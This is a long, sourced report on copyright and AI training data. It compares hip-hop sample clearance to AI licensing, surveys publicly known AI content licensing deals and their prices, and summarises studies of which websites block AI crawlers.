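| High | $5,000 or 2.5¢ a copy; 25% | $15,000 or 5¢ a copy; 40% | $25,000 or 10¢ a copy; 50% |

Famous songs cost far more. A small sample of a superstar's recording was priced at $100,000 or 15 cents a copy, and the owner of the composition took the entire new song. Corrado estimates from this list that six keyboard notes from a Michael Jackson record may have cost Kanye West's side between $50,000 and $100,000 for the recording alone.

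McLeod and DiCola identified 81 samples on Public Enemy's *Fear of a Black Planet* (1990) and 125 on the Beastie Boys' *Paul's Boutique* (1989), and estimated the cost of licensing each one. On both albums, the estimated fees per copy exceeded what a copy earned. The sales figures come from Boing Boing's *Creative License* (2011) and the total losses from Governance Across Borders' *Bordercrossing Books* (2015), both reviews of McLeod and DiCola's book.

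| | *Fear of a Black Planet* | *Paul's Boutique* |
|---|---|---|
| Samples identified | 81 | 125 |
| Copies sold | 1.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Loss per copy | $4.47 | $7.87 |
| Loss per copy × copies sold | $6,705,000 | $19,675,000 |
| Total loss | $6,786,000 | $19,800,000 |
| Difference | $81,000 | $125,000 |

The difference in the last row is exactly $1,000 per sample, so McLeod and DiCola probably added a flat charge of that size for the work of clearing each one. That charge makes up about 1 percent of the loss on either album. Almost all the rest would have gone to the owners in fees.

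The rest of the loss grows with sales, which suggests that the samples were priced mainly at per-copy rates. If a sample costs either $15,000 or five cents a copy, the lump sum is cheaper once an album sells more than 300,000 copies. At 2.5 million copies, the royalty comes to $125,000. An owner who expected a hit would probably have refused the lump sum. Hank Shocklee, who led Public Enemy's production team, recalled in an interview excerpted in Boing Boing's *Public Enemy's history of copyright in hip hop* (2004) that the price of buying out a sound gradually rose from about $1,500 to $7,500. Owners then added "rollover" rates, which charge the artist again as sales grow.

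McLeod told the Los Angeles Times (*Beastie Boys' sampling in 'Paul's Boutique' again in spotlight*, 2012) that the estimates were extremely conservative. Two of the assumptions support this. Willey notes that the prices are for licences bought before release, when an artist can still drop a sample. The sample count for *Paul's Boutique* may also be low, since elsewhere in the book McLeod and DiCola guess that the album has between 100 and 300.

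However, negotiated prices would have differed from the asking prices. Owners earn nothing if their price stops an album from being released, so some would have accepted less, and the producers could have dropped the most expensive samples. The Beastie Boys reportedly paid about $250,000 for clearances at the time, or ten cents for each copy later sold, although that didn't cover every sample. The estimates are good evidence that nobody would release these albums intact at 2011 prices, but much weaker evidence of what an album would cost if its makers had planned for those prices from the start.

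### Who paid and who went without permission

Most of the evidence on who could afford to sample comes from interviews and individual cases. El-P, a rapper who owned the independent label Def Jux, told McLeod and DiCola that only people who could pay were still able to sample. Corrado puts the recording budget of an up-and-coming artist on a major label at about $150,000 an album. At the prices McLeod and DiCola list, that would buy the recording rights to ten moderate samples of high-profile songs and leave nothing for the studio. Independent artists have smaller budgets and, as Willey points out, lack the contacts at publishing companies that get a request answered quickly.

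Even famous independent artists had trouble with clearance. Lupe Fiasco's first fully independent album came out more than a year and a half late because he couldn't clear samples in four songs. Chance the Rapper left a finished song off *Coloring Book* (2016) because he couldn't get a licence for it. These cases show that money was not the only obstacle, but neither artist is typical.

Less successful artists often sampled without permission. Metcalf argues that most independent hip-hop and electronic musicians never clear samples, and that owners rarely pursue them because a lawsuit costs more than a small record can repay. He assumes a break-even point of 40,000 copies for the sake of argument. Danger Mouse pressed 3,000 copies of *The Grey Album* (2004), which combined Jay-Z's vocals with Beatles recordings, and stopped when the owners objected. Girl Talk, a DJ whose *All Day* (2010)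 contains 237 recognisable samples, licensed none of them and, as of Corrado's article, had never been sued. The head of his label thought the owners feared losing a fair-use case that other samplers could then rely on.

Nobody has counted the records released with uncleared samples. If artists who sold few records could ignore the rules, the charts overstate how much sampling declined, because they leave those artists out. Watson's finding that prominent artists reduced their sampling the most is consistent with this.

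An uncleared sample could lead to a lawsuit decades later. In 2006 the rock band the Knack sued Run-DMC over a guitar riff on a 1986 record, along with Apple, Amazon and other companies that sold it. In a lawsuit over a sample on Notorious B.I.G.'s *Ready to Die*, a court awarded the sample's owners more than $4 million, and the label had to remove the sample before it could sell the album again. Clearing a sample did not always cover later uses. De La Soul discovered that their old licences did not cover digital sales, according to The Music Network's *How using samples can bankrupt artists*. When a new owner later paid to clear the group's recordings, some samples remained unavailable. The owner cut a whole collage, "Cool Breeze on the Rocks", the journalist Dan Charnas told WNYC Studios' *Silenced Samples*.

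### Whether sampling helped the original songs

*Sampling Increases Music Sales* (Schuster, Mitchell and Brown, 2019) tested an argument copyright owners often make, that unlicensed use reduces their sales. It examined songs sampled by hits on Billboard's year-end charts from 2006 to 2015 and found that their sales rose after the new songs came out, at 99.99 percent statistical significance. The increase was associated with samples that included the original lyrics or ran throughout the new song. Both make the source easier to recognise, which fits the explanation that listeners hear a sample and look for the original.

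Schuster had earlier compared sales of the songs sampled on Girl Talk's *All Day* in the years before and after its release. Those sales also rose, but the result was significant only at the 92.5 percent level, short of the 95 percent that researchers usually require. The 2019 study has stronger statistical support. However, it follows songs sampled in hits, and producers may choose music that is already coming back into fashion. It also can't show whether an obscure record increases sales of the songs it samples.

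Some older musicians benefited. Willey reports that several of George Clinton's out-of-print albums returned to the shops because younger artists had sampled them. But the money went to copyright owners, who often weren't the performers. Clyde Stubblefield played the drum break in James Brown's "Funky Drummer", one of the most sampled passages in hip-hop. According to Behr, Negus and Street in *The sampling continuum*, he received his session fee but no royalties, because he held no copyright in the song.

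### Pre-cleared music and compulsory licences

One way to avoid negotiating is to build a catalogue of music whose owners have agreed to sampling in advance. Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes standard licences for free reuse, offered three sampling licences in 2005 but retired them two years later for lack of demand. Musicians can still release songs for reuse under its general licences, but Corrado explains that they can't withdraw permission if a song becomes a hit. Owners of valuable music therefore had little reason to join, and theirs was often the music producers wanted to sample.

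A compulsory (or statutory) licence would remove owners' right to refuse. Metcalf proposed one for sampling, modelled on the licence for cover versions. He argued that owners would also gain, because they would collect from small artists who currently pay nothing. Corrado favoured a compulsory licence for recordings and a central registry for compositions. Willey wanted Congress to let anyone sample up to seven seconds for free. Congress has adopted none of these proposals, so nobody knows how producers would have responded to cheap and certain permission.

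### Testing the comparison with AI

The obvious difference between sampling and training is scale, because a training corpus draws on millions of owners. Corrado reports that firms specialising in sample clearance charge at least $500 for each negotiation. At that rate, negotiating with the owners of ten million websites would cost $5 billion before any of them received a fee. A developer can avoid most of this cost by dealing with owners of large collections. Stratton (2025) argues in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers’ Works Is Feasible* that a licensing market can work for publishers. That may well be right, but it doesn't help with the millions of small sites that have no publisher to represent them.

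Producers got no similar saving from a large catalogue, because every sample had its own price. Mcleish found that they responded by using fewer samples. A developer under the same pressure would probably take text from fewer owners, although the total amount of text might hardly change.

A single work is also worth much less to a developer than a sample is to a musician. ABKCO could demand all of the Verve's royalties because the song depended on the sample. A language model would barely change if one blog or novel were missing, so almost no single owner can hold up its release. For most web pages, the cost of finding the owner and agreeing terms would exceed any reasonable fee, which reverses the pattern in McLeod and DiCola's estimates. Owners have more power when one body controls much of the available text in a language, as GAMS found with Slovenia's national library. They also have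 more power over developers who train before asking, because those developers can't easily remove a work from a finished model.

Substitutes are easier to find for text than for samples. Dean Garfield, a film-industry executive who had worked for the record labels' trade group, told McLeod and DiCola that a producer who was refused one snippet could use another. This argument is weak for hip-hop, where producers often wanted a particular sound and the memories attached to it. It is stronger for training data, since dozens of outlets may report the same event and copyright does not protect the facts in their articles. But it fails if most of the newspapers in a language refuse at once, because few other accounts remain.

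Listeners can often recognise a sample in a new song and look up the original, so the sample's owner may gain sales. A chatbot's answer usually contains no recognisable piece of any one training document, so readers have nothing to look up. The exceptions are passages that a model has memorised and systems that cite the pages they retrieve. Readers may also use the answer instead of the original, whereas a hip-hop song is less likely to replace the funk record it samples.

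Training on a work is harder to detect than sampling it. Anyone can hear a sample on a record, and even so the Knack took two decades to notice one taken from their music. A copyright owner usually learns about training from a published corpus, from documents disclosed in a lawsuit, or from a model that repeats a long passage. Underground rappers avoided attention by selling few copies, but a developer can avoid it by keeping its training data secret, even if it has many customers. Developers who publish their data are easier to sue, so strict enforcement could discourage publication.

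Sampling and AI also differ in who bears the legal risk. Some record labels passed it to artists by contract, and companies that later used a song could be liable without knowing it contained a sample, as the makers of the film with the N.W.A song learned. AI developers usually choose their own training data and carry most of the risk themselves, so a licence partly insures them against losing a lawsuit. Anthropic could pay its settlement with authors and keep operating, which a small developer could not. If courts decide that a model itself contains copies of its training data, businesses that distribute other companies' models could be in the same position as the film company.

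### What should carry over to training data

The loss of variety is the effect of sample clearance most likely to recur in AI training data. Watson found that producers drew on a narrower range of music once permission became harder to avoid, and developers who must clear their data have a strong reason to favour a few large owners. Researchers could test this by comparing a corpus before and after clearance, counting the owners and measuring how much of the text the largest ones supply. If the cleared corpus had about as many owners, with similar shares of the text, the comparison with hip-hop would be wrong on this point.

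The gap between rich and poor artists should carry over to AI developers, because negotiating a deal costs a small developer roughly as much as a large one. Economists have tried to model how far this reduces the number of competitors, which also depends on prices and on what data is free. Deals announced in the press can't show whether small developers leave out restricted works or use them quietly. Confidential surveys or records from lawsuits might, particularly if they covered developers of different sizes working in the same language or field.

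McLeod and DiCola's dollar figures should not apply to AI training, because they depend on the value of recognisable sounds in a particular song, and a developer doesn't need any particular page. Royalty stacking could recur if many owners each demanded a percentage of an AI company's revenue, but not if they shared a single royalty, as in India's proposal. The licensing contracts would show which arrangement is more common.

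The rise in sales is also unlikely to carry over to ordinary chatbot answers, because it seems to depend on people recognising the source. Products that link to their sources could be an exception. Developers could test this by showing links to a random half of a product's sources, then comparing visits and sales with those of the other half.

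## What AI companies have licensed, and from whom

Companies that build commercial AI models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't measure how much of it is licensed. They can count licensing deals, and since 2023 AI companies have announced, or reporters have uncovered, around a hundred covering news, photographs, music, academic books and social media posts. These deals are better evidence of which owners AI companies ask for permission than of what their models were trained on, because many of them cover uses other than training.

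### Counting the deals

Rob Kelly, who once ran a magazine company's licensing business, keeps the best-known count of AI content licensing deals in his newsletter, Media and the Machine. Its *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) listed 91 deals in June 2026. News publishers had signed 48 of them, owners of music and other audio 16, and owners of images and video 12. Reddit had five and Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, had six, so the two probably account for most of the remaining 15. Kelly's count had reached 99 by September, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026).

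Kelly counted 12 deals in 2023 and 28 in 2024, and projected 36 for 2026. In December 2025, Media and the Machine's *AI Content Deals Hit New High* reported 10 deals before July, when the internet company Cloudflare began offering new tools to block AI crawlers, and 22 afterwards. Those numbers only make sense as a count for 2025 alone, so Kelly's own figures suggest 32 deals that year, more than in 2024, although he called 2025 a dip. That leaves 19 for the first half of 2026, about half of the 36 he projected for the year. Kelly credits the blocking tools with part of the increase, although Meta and Microsoft also started buying heavily in the same months.

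Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, had 41 entries in its list of news deals at the end of May 2026. This total is not directly comparable with Kelly's 48 because Press Gazette often puts several publishers in one entry, and four of its entries concern stock photographs or academic publishing. The two lists also have different gaps. Kelly's sources include an OpenAI announcement of a deal with Grupo Folha, a Brazilian newspaper company. Press Gazette has no entry for that deal, though it lists Folha as suing OpenAI and as a partner in a Google pilot. *Outsell AI Licensing Deal Tracker* (Logue, 2026) describes a third tracker, which had more than 90 publicly disclosed deals in June 2026.

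That agreement suggests the trackers have caught most of the deals that became public. It is little evidence about the private ones, since the trackers all depend on press releases and news reports. Kelly quotes a former Meta dealmaker who thinks there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one, which would mean 4,500 to 9,100 private deals as of June 2026. This is one person's guess, but even if it is ten times too high, most deals would be missing from the public list.

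The private deals probably also cover different material from the public ones. Journalists write about sales of journalism, and newspaper companies have reason to tell shareholders about new income. One broker told Kelly he had sold recordings of dog barks, and brokers like him have much less reason to announce their sales. The 48 news deals are therefore a poor guide to the share of news in licensed data.

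### What the known deals cost

Quartz and Press Gazette have collected most of the known prices. The figures come from the companies involved or from reporting by the Wall Street Journal, Reuters, Bloomberg, Publishers Weekly and Inside Higher Ed. The buyer and seller rarely both confirm a price.

| Seller and buyer | Reported price | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp to OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years | Wall Street Journal, 2024 |
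| News Corp to Meta | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | Wall Street Journal, 2026 |
| New York Times to Amazon | $20–25 million a year | Wall Street Journal, 2025 |
| Reddit to Google | About $60 million a year | Reuters, 2024 |
| Reddit to all buyers | At least $203 million over two to three years | Reddit's share-listing documents, 2024 |
| Shutterstock to all buyers | $104 million in 2023; $138 million expected in 2024 | Its chief executive, to Bloomberg |
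| Wiley to undisclosed buyers | $23 million, then $21 million | Publishers Weekly |
| Informa (owner of Taylor & Francis) to Microsoft | More than $10 million at first, then three annual payments | Informa's trading update, 2024 |
| Informa to all buyers | More than $75 million expected in 2024 | Inside Higher Ed |

The Reddit total is the most reliable figure here because it comes from the company's filing for its share listing, and misstating contracts in such a filing breaks securities law. The technology news site 404 Media found the figure there. The News Corp figures come from a newspaper that News Corp owns, which presumably had good access to the facts but was reporting on its own parent company.

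Most publishers were offered far less than News Corp's $50 million or so a year. According to Press Gazette, OpenAI was offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year in 2024. Quartz puts the Financial Times at $5–10 million a year and Axel Springer, the German owner of *Bild* and Politico, at about $13 million. The number of articles can't easily explain why News Corp gets at least ten times the ordinary offer, and prestige and the ability to sue may explain more of the gap.

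These sums are also small relative to the sellers' revenue. News Corp's deals with OpenAI and Meta could together bring in about $100 million a year. That would be roughly 1 percent of its annual revenue, based on the $2.28 billion that Ehsan (2026) reports for its latest quarter in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*. Reddit's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $895 million, according to EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026). Advertising supplied $847 million of it, according to Rijo's *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (2026). That leaves $48 million, about 5 percent, for everything else Reddit sells, including data. Kelly points out that licensing costs a publisher almost nothing, so nearly all of the fee is profit.

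Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the largest sum anyone has paid over training data. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval in July 2026. *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91 percent of them.

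The $3,000 per book is compensation for pirated copies that Anthropic had already made, though people sometimes quote it as the price of training on a book. It does not license the authors' next books. The parties negotiated it knowing that American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully copies. Judge Alsup's ruling in the same case lets a developer buy and scan a printed copy, which costs far less. While that ruling stands, rights owners can't expect much more than the cost of buying and scanning unless they offer something a scan can't provide, such as clean files or protection if the ruling is reversed on appeal.

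### Training licences and retrieval licences

AI companies license works for two uses, training and retrieval. Under a training licence, the developer adds the works to the model's training data, and training on them changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Under a retrieval licence, the works go into a searchable index. When a user asks a question, software finds the best-matching passages in the index and adds them to the model's input. The model writes an answer from those passages, often with a link to the source. Its weights don't change, so it keeps nothing from the passages after it answers.

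The French newspaper *Le Monde* has licensed its journalism to two AI companies on different terms. Its 2024 deal with OpenAI lets the company train on that journalism and show summaries of it in ChatGPT. Its 2025 deal with Perplexity, a search start-up, covers answers with links but excludes training. Each counts as one deal in a tracker, but only the OpenAI deal could change a training corpus.

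Kelly tracks how many deals include live access, meaning a continuing feed of current material for use in answers:

| Year | All deals | Deals with live access |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12 | 2 |
| 2024 | 28 | 11 |
| 2025 | 32 (from his December 2025 count) | 18 |
| 2026, projected in June | 36 | 34 |

The last row is a forecast from half a year of data, but in 2025 more than half of all deals already included live access. This rise doesn't by itself mean that training deals have declined, because a deal can include both rights. Kelly told The Media Copilot that the vast majority of the deals announced in 2024 included training, and that training is now the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 percent. The real decline may be smaller than these figures suggest, since a deal can include training without emphasising it.

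Press Gazette's descriptions of individual deals provide an independent check. The publication mentions training outright in seven of its 41 entries and suggests it in five more, such as News Corp's deal with OpenAI, which covers the use of News Corp articles in OpenAI's language models. These 12 include eight of the 11 entries dated before June 2024, but only four of the 30 since then. The clearest of those four is Amazon's agreement with the New York Times, which covers both training and display.

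On this reading, Press Gazette found signs of training in only five of its 18 entries from 2024, well short of Kelly's "vast majority". Announcements often don't mention training. Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* notes that the announcement of the Guardian's deal with OpenAI doesn't refer to training rights, which could mean that the Guardian refused them or that neither side wanted to publicize them. The two sources agree that training has become less prominent but disagree on how common it was at first.

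In Press Gazette's list, developers began to move away from paying for training about a year before the June 2025 rulings in which American judges called it fair use, so the rulings don't explain the change well. A change in products fits the timing better. OpenAI was testing a search engine by the summer of 2024 and needed current articles to summarise and link to. In Loeb & Loeb (2025), a lawyer at that firm compared the new deals to search-engine marketing, with publishers hoping to appear higher in chatbots' answers.

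The shift weakens the claim that licensing shapes pretraining data. In the earlier formula for selective clearance, a source's share of the corpus depends on the fraction of its text that the developer may use for training, and a retrieval licence does not change that fraction. A newspaper could earn millions of dollars a year from an AI company that trained on none of its articles, or that trained on them without permission and relied on fair use.

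Training licences probably also change the mix of training data less than the headlines suggest. If 50 publishers each licensed 20 years of articles, at 100 articles a day and 600 words an article, they would supply about 22 billion words. That is about 0.2 percent of a ten-trillion-word corpus, or about 1 percent if the developer showed the model every article five times. Much of this text was already on the open web, so a crawler may have collected it before the publisher signed a contract.

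Licences add more to training data when they cover material that web crawlers can't reach. Wiley and Taylor & Francis license academic work that is mostly behind paywalls. Shutterstock supplies images and video with descriptions, which developers need to teach a model how words relate to pictures. OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Shutterstock runs for six years and covers images, videos, music and their descriptions. Synthesia, which makes video avatars, took a research licence in 2025 to test training on Shutterstock's videos. The public record still contains many training deals for pictures and video, and a few large libraries can supply a meaningful share of the data.

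Reddit planned to test a mode that shows pages only to logged-in users, partly to stop AI companies from scraping them, according to *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026). If that becomes permanent, developers will need a contract to get new Reddit posts.

Courtney Radsch, a researcher on journalism and technology markets, rejects the division between training and retrieval rights. In Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), she argues that the two are layers of one product, because a model could not turn a retrieved article into a good answer if it hadn't first learned to write by training on publishers' work. Paying only for retrieval, she says, treats the training data as free. Her argument about what AI companies owe is strong if training does need permission. It doesn't make retrieval deals better evidence of what is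 in the training corpus, since the unpaid text is there with or without a deal.

### The deals of late 2026

It is hard to tell from recent deals what a buyer has obtained. Anthropic had no publicly known licence with a news publisher until November 2026, when Adweek, citing two people familiar with the deal, reported an agreement with the Associated Press. On election night, Claude answered questions about polling with data credited to the agency. Ehsan notes that the report did not mention election results, race calls or the agency's archive, and neither side disclosed a price. There is no public evidence that the deal added anything to Claude's training data. A data seller told Kelly he thought Anthropic had already been paying for content privately. If he is right, the Associated Press agreement was only the first to reach the press.

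Condé Nast, the publisher of *Vogue* and the *New Yorker*, has an AI licensing deal with Meta. The deal became public because Condé Nast's departing chief executive mentioned it at an internal meeting attended by about 5,000 employees. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. The deal's price and scope remain unknown.

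Meta signed earlier deals with CNN, Fox News and others in December 2025. Davies describes them as a way to bring the sellers' content into Llama, Meta's language model, which suggests training. Press Gazette describes them as a way to add more real-time content to Meta's assistant, which suggests retrieval. One of the sellers, People Inc., calls its contract an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal", which could include either. Nobody can settle the question without the contracts. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026) warns that both parties have confirmed only a minority of the deals on its list.

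### Who buys and who sells

OpenAI has the most public deals. It had 24 of Kelly's 91, almost twice as many as Microsoft or Meta, and 17 of Press Gazette's 41. Perplexity appears in five of the Press Gazette entries, Microsoft and the search start-up ProRata in four each, Meta and Amazon in three each, and Google in two. The European developer Mistral, Synthesia and the image company Bria have one each. No Chinese developer is on the Press Gazette list, although Chinese companies make the strongest open models.

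Five of the seven entries that plainly mention training also belong to OpenAI. For text, the public record of training licences is nearly a record of one company's purchases in 2023 and early 2024, so it is a poor guide to the training data of developers in general. OpenAI may have made these deals more to reduce legal risk than to get data. When the Associated Press licensed its archive back to 1985, a professor told the agency that the deal would leave OpenAI with trusted text if a court later made the company delete other material.

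The smaller buyers mostly pay by sharing revenue. ProRata promises publishers half the income from its answers, split according to how much each one contributed, and Perplexity began by sharing advertising money. Those terms let a start-up sign a publisher without much cash, but the publisher earns little until the product does. Kelly told The Media Copilot that, as far as he knew, ProRata's publishers hadn't yet been paid.

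Most of the named sellers are large and English-speaking. Only 12 of Press Gazette's 41 entries include a seller based outside the English-speaking countries, and half of those are group announcements that also include American or British publishers. The entries that plainly mention training cover a narrower range of sellers, whose main languages other than English are German, French and Spanish, through Axel Springer, *Le Monde* and Prisa, the owner of *El País*. Schibsted's Norwegian and Swedish papers have a deal with OpenAI, but Press Gazette describes it as covering current news in answers. Newspapers from Indonesia, India and South America appear mainly in a Google pilot that Press Gazette says isn't a licensing deal.

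A former Google executive told the Reuters Institute, a research centre for journalism at Oxford, that OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. If that is right, a model's licensed news from each country would come from a single newspaper group. In Germany that would be Axel Springer, whose papers have a distinct political outlook, and the licensed text would leave out the regional press. Crawled web pages would still supply other German text, so the effect on the whole corpus would be modest unless a court or a new law required permission for all training text.

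Some deals in the trackers have little to do with copyright. Wikipedia's open licence already lets anyone reuse its text for free, so Wikimedia's six deals sell a fast, reliable feed rather than permission. Yelp's recent deal with OpenAI adds a button to ChatGPT that lets a user request a quote from a plumber, and Yelp gets the lead. Counting these deals as training licences would overstate how much data has been cleared.

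### Owners without a deal

Radsch divides the market into three tiers. At the top are confidential deals between AI companies and famous publishers, which are also best able to sue. Below them are intermediaries such as ProRata and TollBit, which offer smaller publishers a way to charge for access. The third tier contains local newspapers, regional broadcasters, Indigenous and non-English media, and individual writers, who are almost entirely absent from the market. Her account draws on a study she co-wrote for the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies. The study is based on more than 35 interviews and consultations, according to the institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*. Those interviews can't show how many small owners asked for a deal and were refused, but the trackers contain very few such owners, which confirms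 that they are largely absent.

Kelly thinks mid-sized publishers are in the worst position. Large publishers have lawyers, and the smallest mostly want chatbots to mention them, but mid-sized ones want to be paid and lack the leverage to insist on it. A 2025 article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, likewise predicts that licensing will favour the largest content owners.

Freelancers have the weakest position. *AI firms are paying millions for journalism*, in The European, quotes an expert who expects AI companies to drop an individual's work rather than negotiate. In the same article, Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, says that licensing for training is largely limited to prominent news sources and companies such as Getty Images that can bundle many works. Vana, a start-up that organises pools of individuals' data, told Axios that typical payouts were a few dollars.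 The main exception is the Bartz settlement, which will pay many book authors but required a class action over piracy.

Trade associations and collectives are trying to license the work of copyright owners whom AI companies don't approach. The News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, has negotiated terms with ProRata and Bria that its 2,200 members can choose to accept. In Denmark, almost the whole news industry bargains through one body, DPCMO. According to the Reuters Institute, Danish publishers have no deal with OpenAI, and DPCMO sued the company in February 2026. Bargaining together kept OpenAI from making a deal with only the biggest Danish paper, but OpenAI has so far paid none of the publishers.

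The Internet Licensing Collective, formerly the RSL Collective, is a non-profit that sells one blanket licence for everything its members have chosen to include. Publishers can opt in through a file on their websites. More than 3,000 media brands had joined by November 2026, when the collective announced Yahoo as its first customer, according to *Yahoo Scout wird erster Kunde des Lizenzkollektivs ILC* (Seyfferth, 2026). Yahoo will use the articles in Scout, its AI search engine.

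Yahoo pays the collective a fee that grows with its revenue from Scout. In *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, Guaglione (2026) reports that the collective's co-founder, Doug Leeds, declined to give the amount. Leeds argued that a fee linked to revenue lets new companies enter the market, since they owe little while they are small. The collective divides the money according to how Scout used each article. Guaglione explains that a publisher whose article only helped to check a fact might get less than the Associated Press would for detailed election results shown with its name (highlighted by Deck, 2026, in Nieman Lab).

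Mather Economics, a firm that analyses publishers' businesses, estimated on the day of the announcement that collective licensing could bring publishers 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue. The estimate comes from an economic model that includes the value of training data. Yahoo's deal doesn't test the estimate, because the deal covers search answers and its price is secret.

The blanket licence could give a small site the same access to a buyer as a national newspaper, which no other publicly known deal does. But its payment rule works only because software can log each article Scout retrieves. Training has no equivalent event to count, because a model draws on billions of documents at once and its output doesn't show which of them produced a sentence. Matthew Sag, a law professor who mapped the licensing market in late 2025, argues that the collective licences used for music wouldn't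 work for training, for technical and economic reasons.

The BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, the Telegraph and Sky News founded the SPUR coalition in February 2026. By October it had more than 80 members in over 20 countries, according to Stanciuc (2026), *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*. SPUR doesn't license anything, and its members negotiate their own deals. Its first technical standard gives AI companies a way to record when they retrieve, use, cite or display an article, and to send those records to the publisher. With these records, a publisher could demand payment for every answer that used its work, but still couldn't tell whether the model had been trained on it.

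## What disappears from web data when sites block AI crawlers

A site's owner can refuse an AI crawler without a lawyer or a contract, by adding two lines to robots.txt that name the crawler and bar it from the whole site. Few owners had much reason to do this before August 2023. That month OpenAI announced GPTBot, the crawler that collects its training text, and published instructions for blocking it, according to the Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers*. In September, Google announced Google-Extended, a name that sites can block to keep their pages out of the training of Google's Gemini models. Owners can also block CCBot, which gathers pages for Common Crawl, to keep their new pages out of every corpus that developers later build from that archive.

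### The first large audit

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of these refusals in *Consent in Crisis*. They took the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to each of three public corpora (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma) and added 10,000 domains picked at random from those found in all three. For each domain, they used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to look up monthly copies of robots.txt and the terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They measured text in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, and counted a token as restricted if its domain barred at least one AI-related crawler from the whole site.

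The share of restricted tokens in the three corpora rose from about 1 percent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 percent by April 2024. Among the largest domains, it rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in a year. News changed most, with the restricted share of news text from the largest domains rising from 3 percent to nearly 45 percent by April 2024.

No single developer faced all of these restrictions, because a site counted as restricted even if it blocked only OpenAI. Among C4's largest domains, 25.9 percent of tokens were off limits to OpenAI's crawlers, 13.3 percent each to Anthropic's and Common Crawl's, 9.8 percent to Google's AI crawler and 4.1 percent to Meta's. Longpre and colleagues think many site owners don't know the names of all the crawlers or can't keep their lists up to date. On 4.5 percent of sites, the owner had blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names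 that Anthropic does not recognise, but not ClaudeBot, the crawler it runs.

Terms of service restrict far more web data than robots.txt does. About 45 percent of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms forbid crawling or AI use, while robots.txt restricted about 5 percent. Most crawlers ignore the terms, which are written for people to read. European courts disagree about whether a refusal in ordinary language is a valid opt-out, and the answer could determine whether 5 percent or 45 percent of a corpus like C4 counts as restricted.

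Longpre and colleagues forecast that robots.txt would restrict another 2 to 4 percent of tokens by April 2025, and a later measurement is consistent with that. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) started with FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of English web pages that a classifier had scored as educational. Deleting every page that a site's robots.txt closed to AI crawlers as of January 2025 removed 8 percent of the corpus's tokens. The mix of topics barely changed, except that news, science and technology made up a smaller share and personal blogs a larger one.

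Opt-outs removed a small share of the whole corpus but a large share of its news. How much this loss matters depends partly on which outlets opted out.

### Which news outlets refuse

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that in September 2025, 10.6 percent of the million websites Chrome users visit most blocked GPTBot in their robots.txt files, and 9.5 percent blocked CCBot. The rate for GPTBot was 25.2 percent among the top thousand sites, over 14 percent among news sites, and only 4 percent among shopping sites.

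Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then looked at 3,668 news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for factual accuracy and political leaning. Of these, 34.2 percent blocked GPTBot, but the share varied widely with their ratings.

| Rating | Outlets blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
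| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

The accuracy and politics ratings probably overlap, so the table can't show whether right-leaning outlets stay open because of their politics or because many of them have low accuracy ratings. The gap between left and right also depends on the measure. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored a larger set of 15,200 domains by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared links to them on Twitter. About 7 percent of the strongly partisan domains on each side blocked GPTBot, against 18.5 percent of those with a balanced audience. In September 2022, before the wave of AI blocks, balanced and partisan domains had blocked CCBot at nearly the same rate (2.6 and 3.0 percent). The difference between centre and extremes is therefore recent, and it appears on both scales.

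*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. Among those with a valid robots.txt, 60.0 percent of the reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, against 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. Many misinformation sites have no robots.txt, so the figures for all working sites are 58 and 7 percent. The reputable sites' rate had risen from 23 percent in September 2023 to 50 percent four months later, while the misinformation sites' rate never reached 10 percent. Like Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study, this one takes its labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, so the two are not fully independent. That site's judgements are partly subjective and mostly cover English-language outlets.

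Popularity accounts for some of the gap at the very top, but not for most of it. Reputable sites tend to be bigger, and bigger sites block more. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that reputable and misinformation sites blocked AI crawlers at similar rates among roughly the 10,000 most popular sites, but diverged below that. Of 14 of the most popular misinformation sites they checked by hand, ten had no rule against any AI crawler. They suggest that misinformation sites may lack the awareness, technical skill or desire to keep crawlers out.

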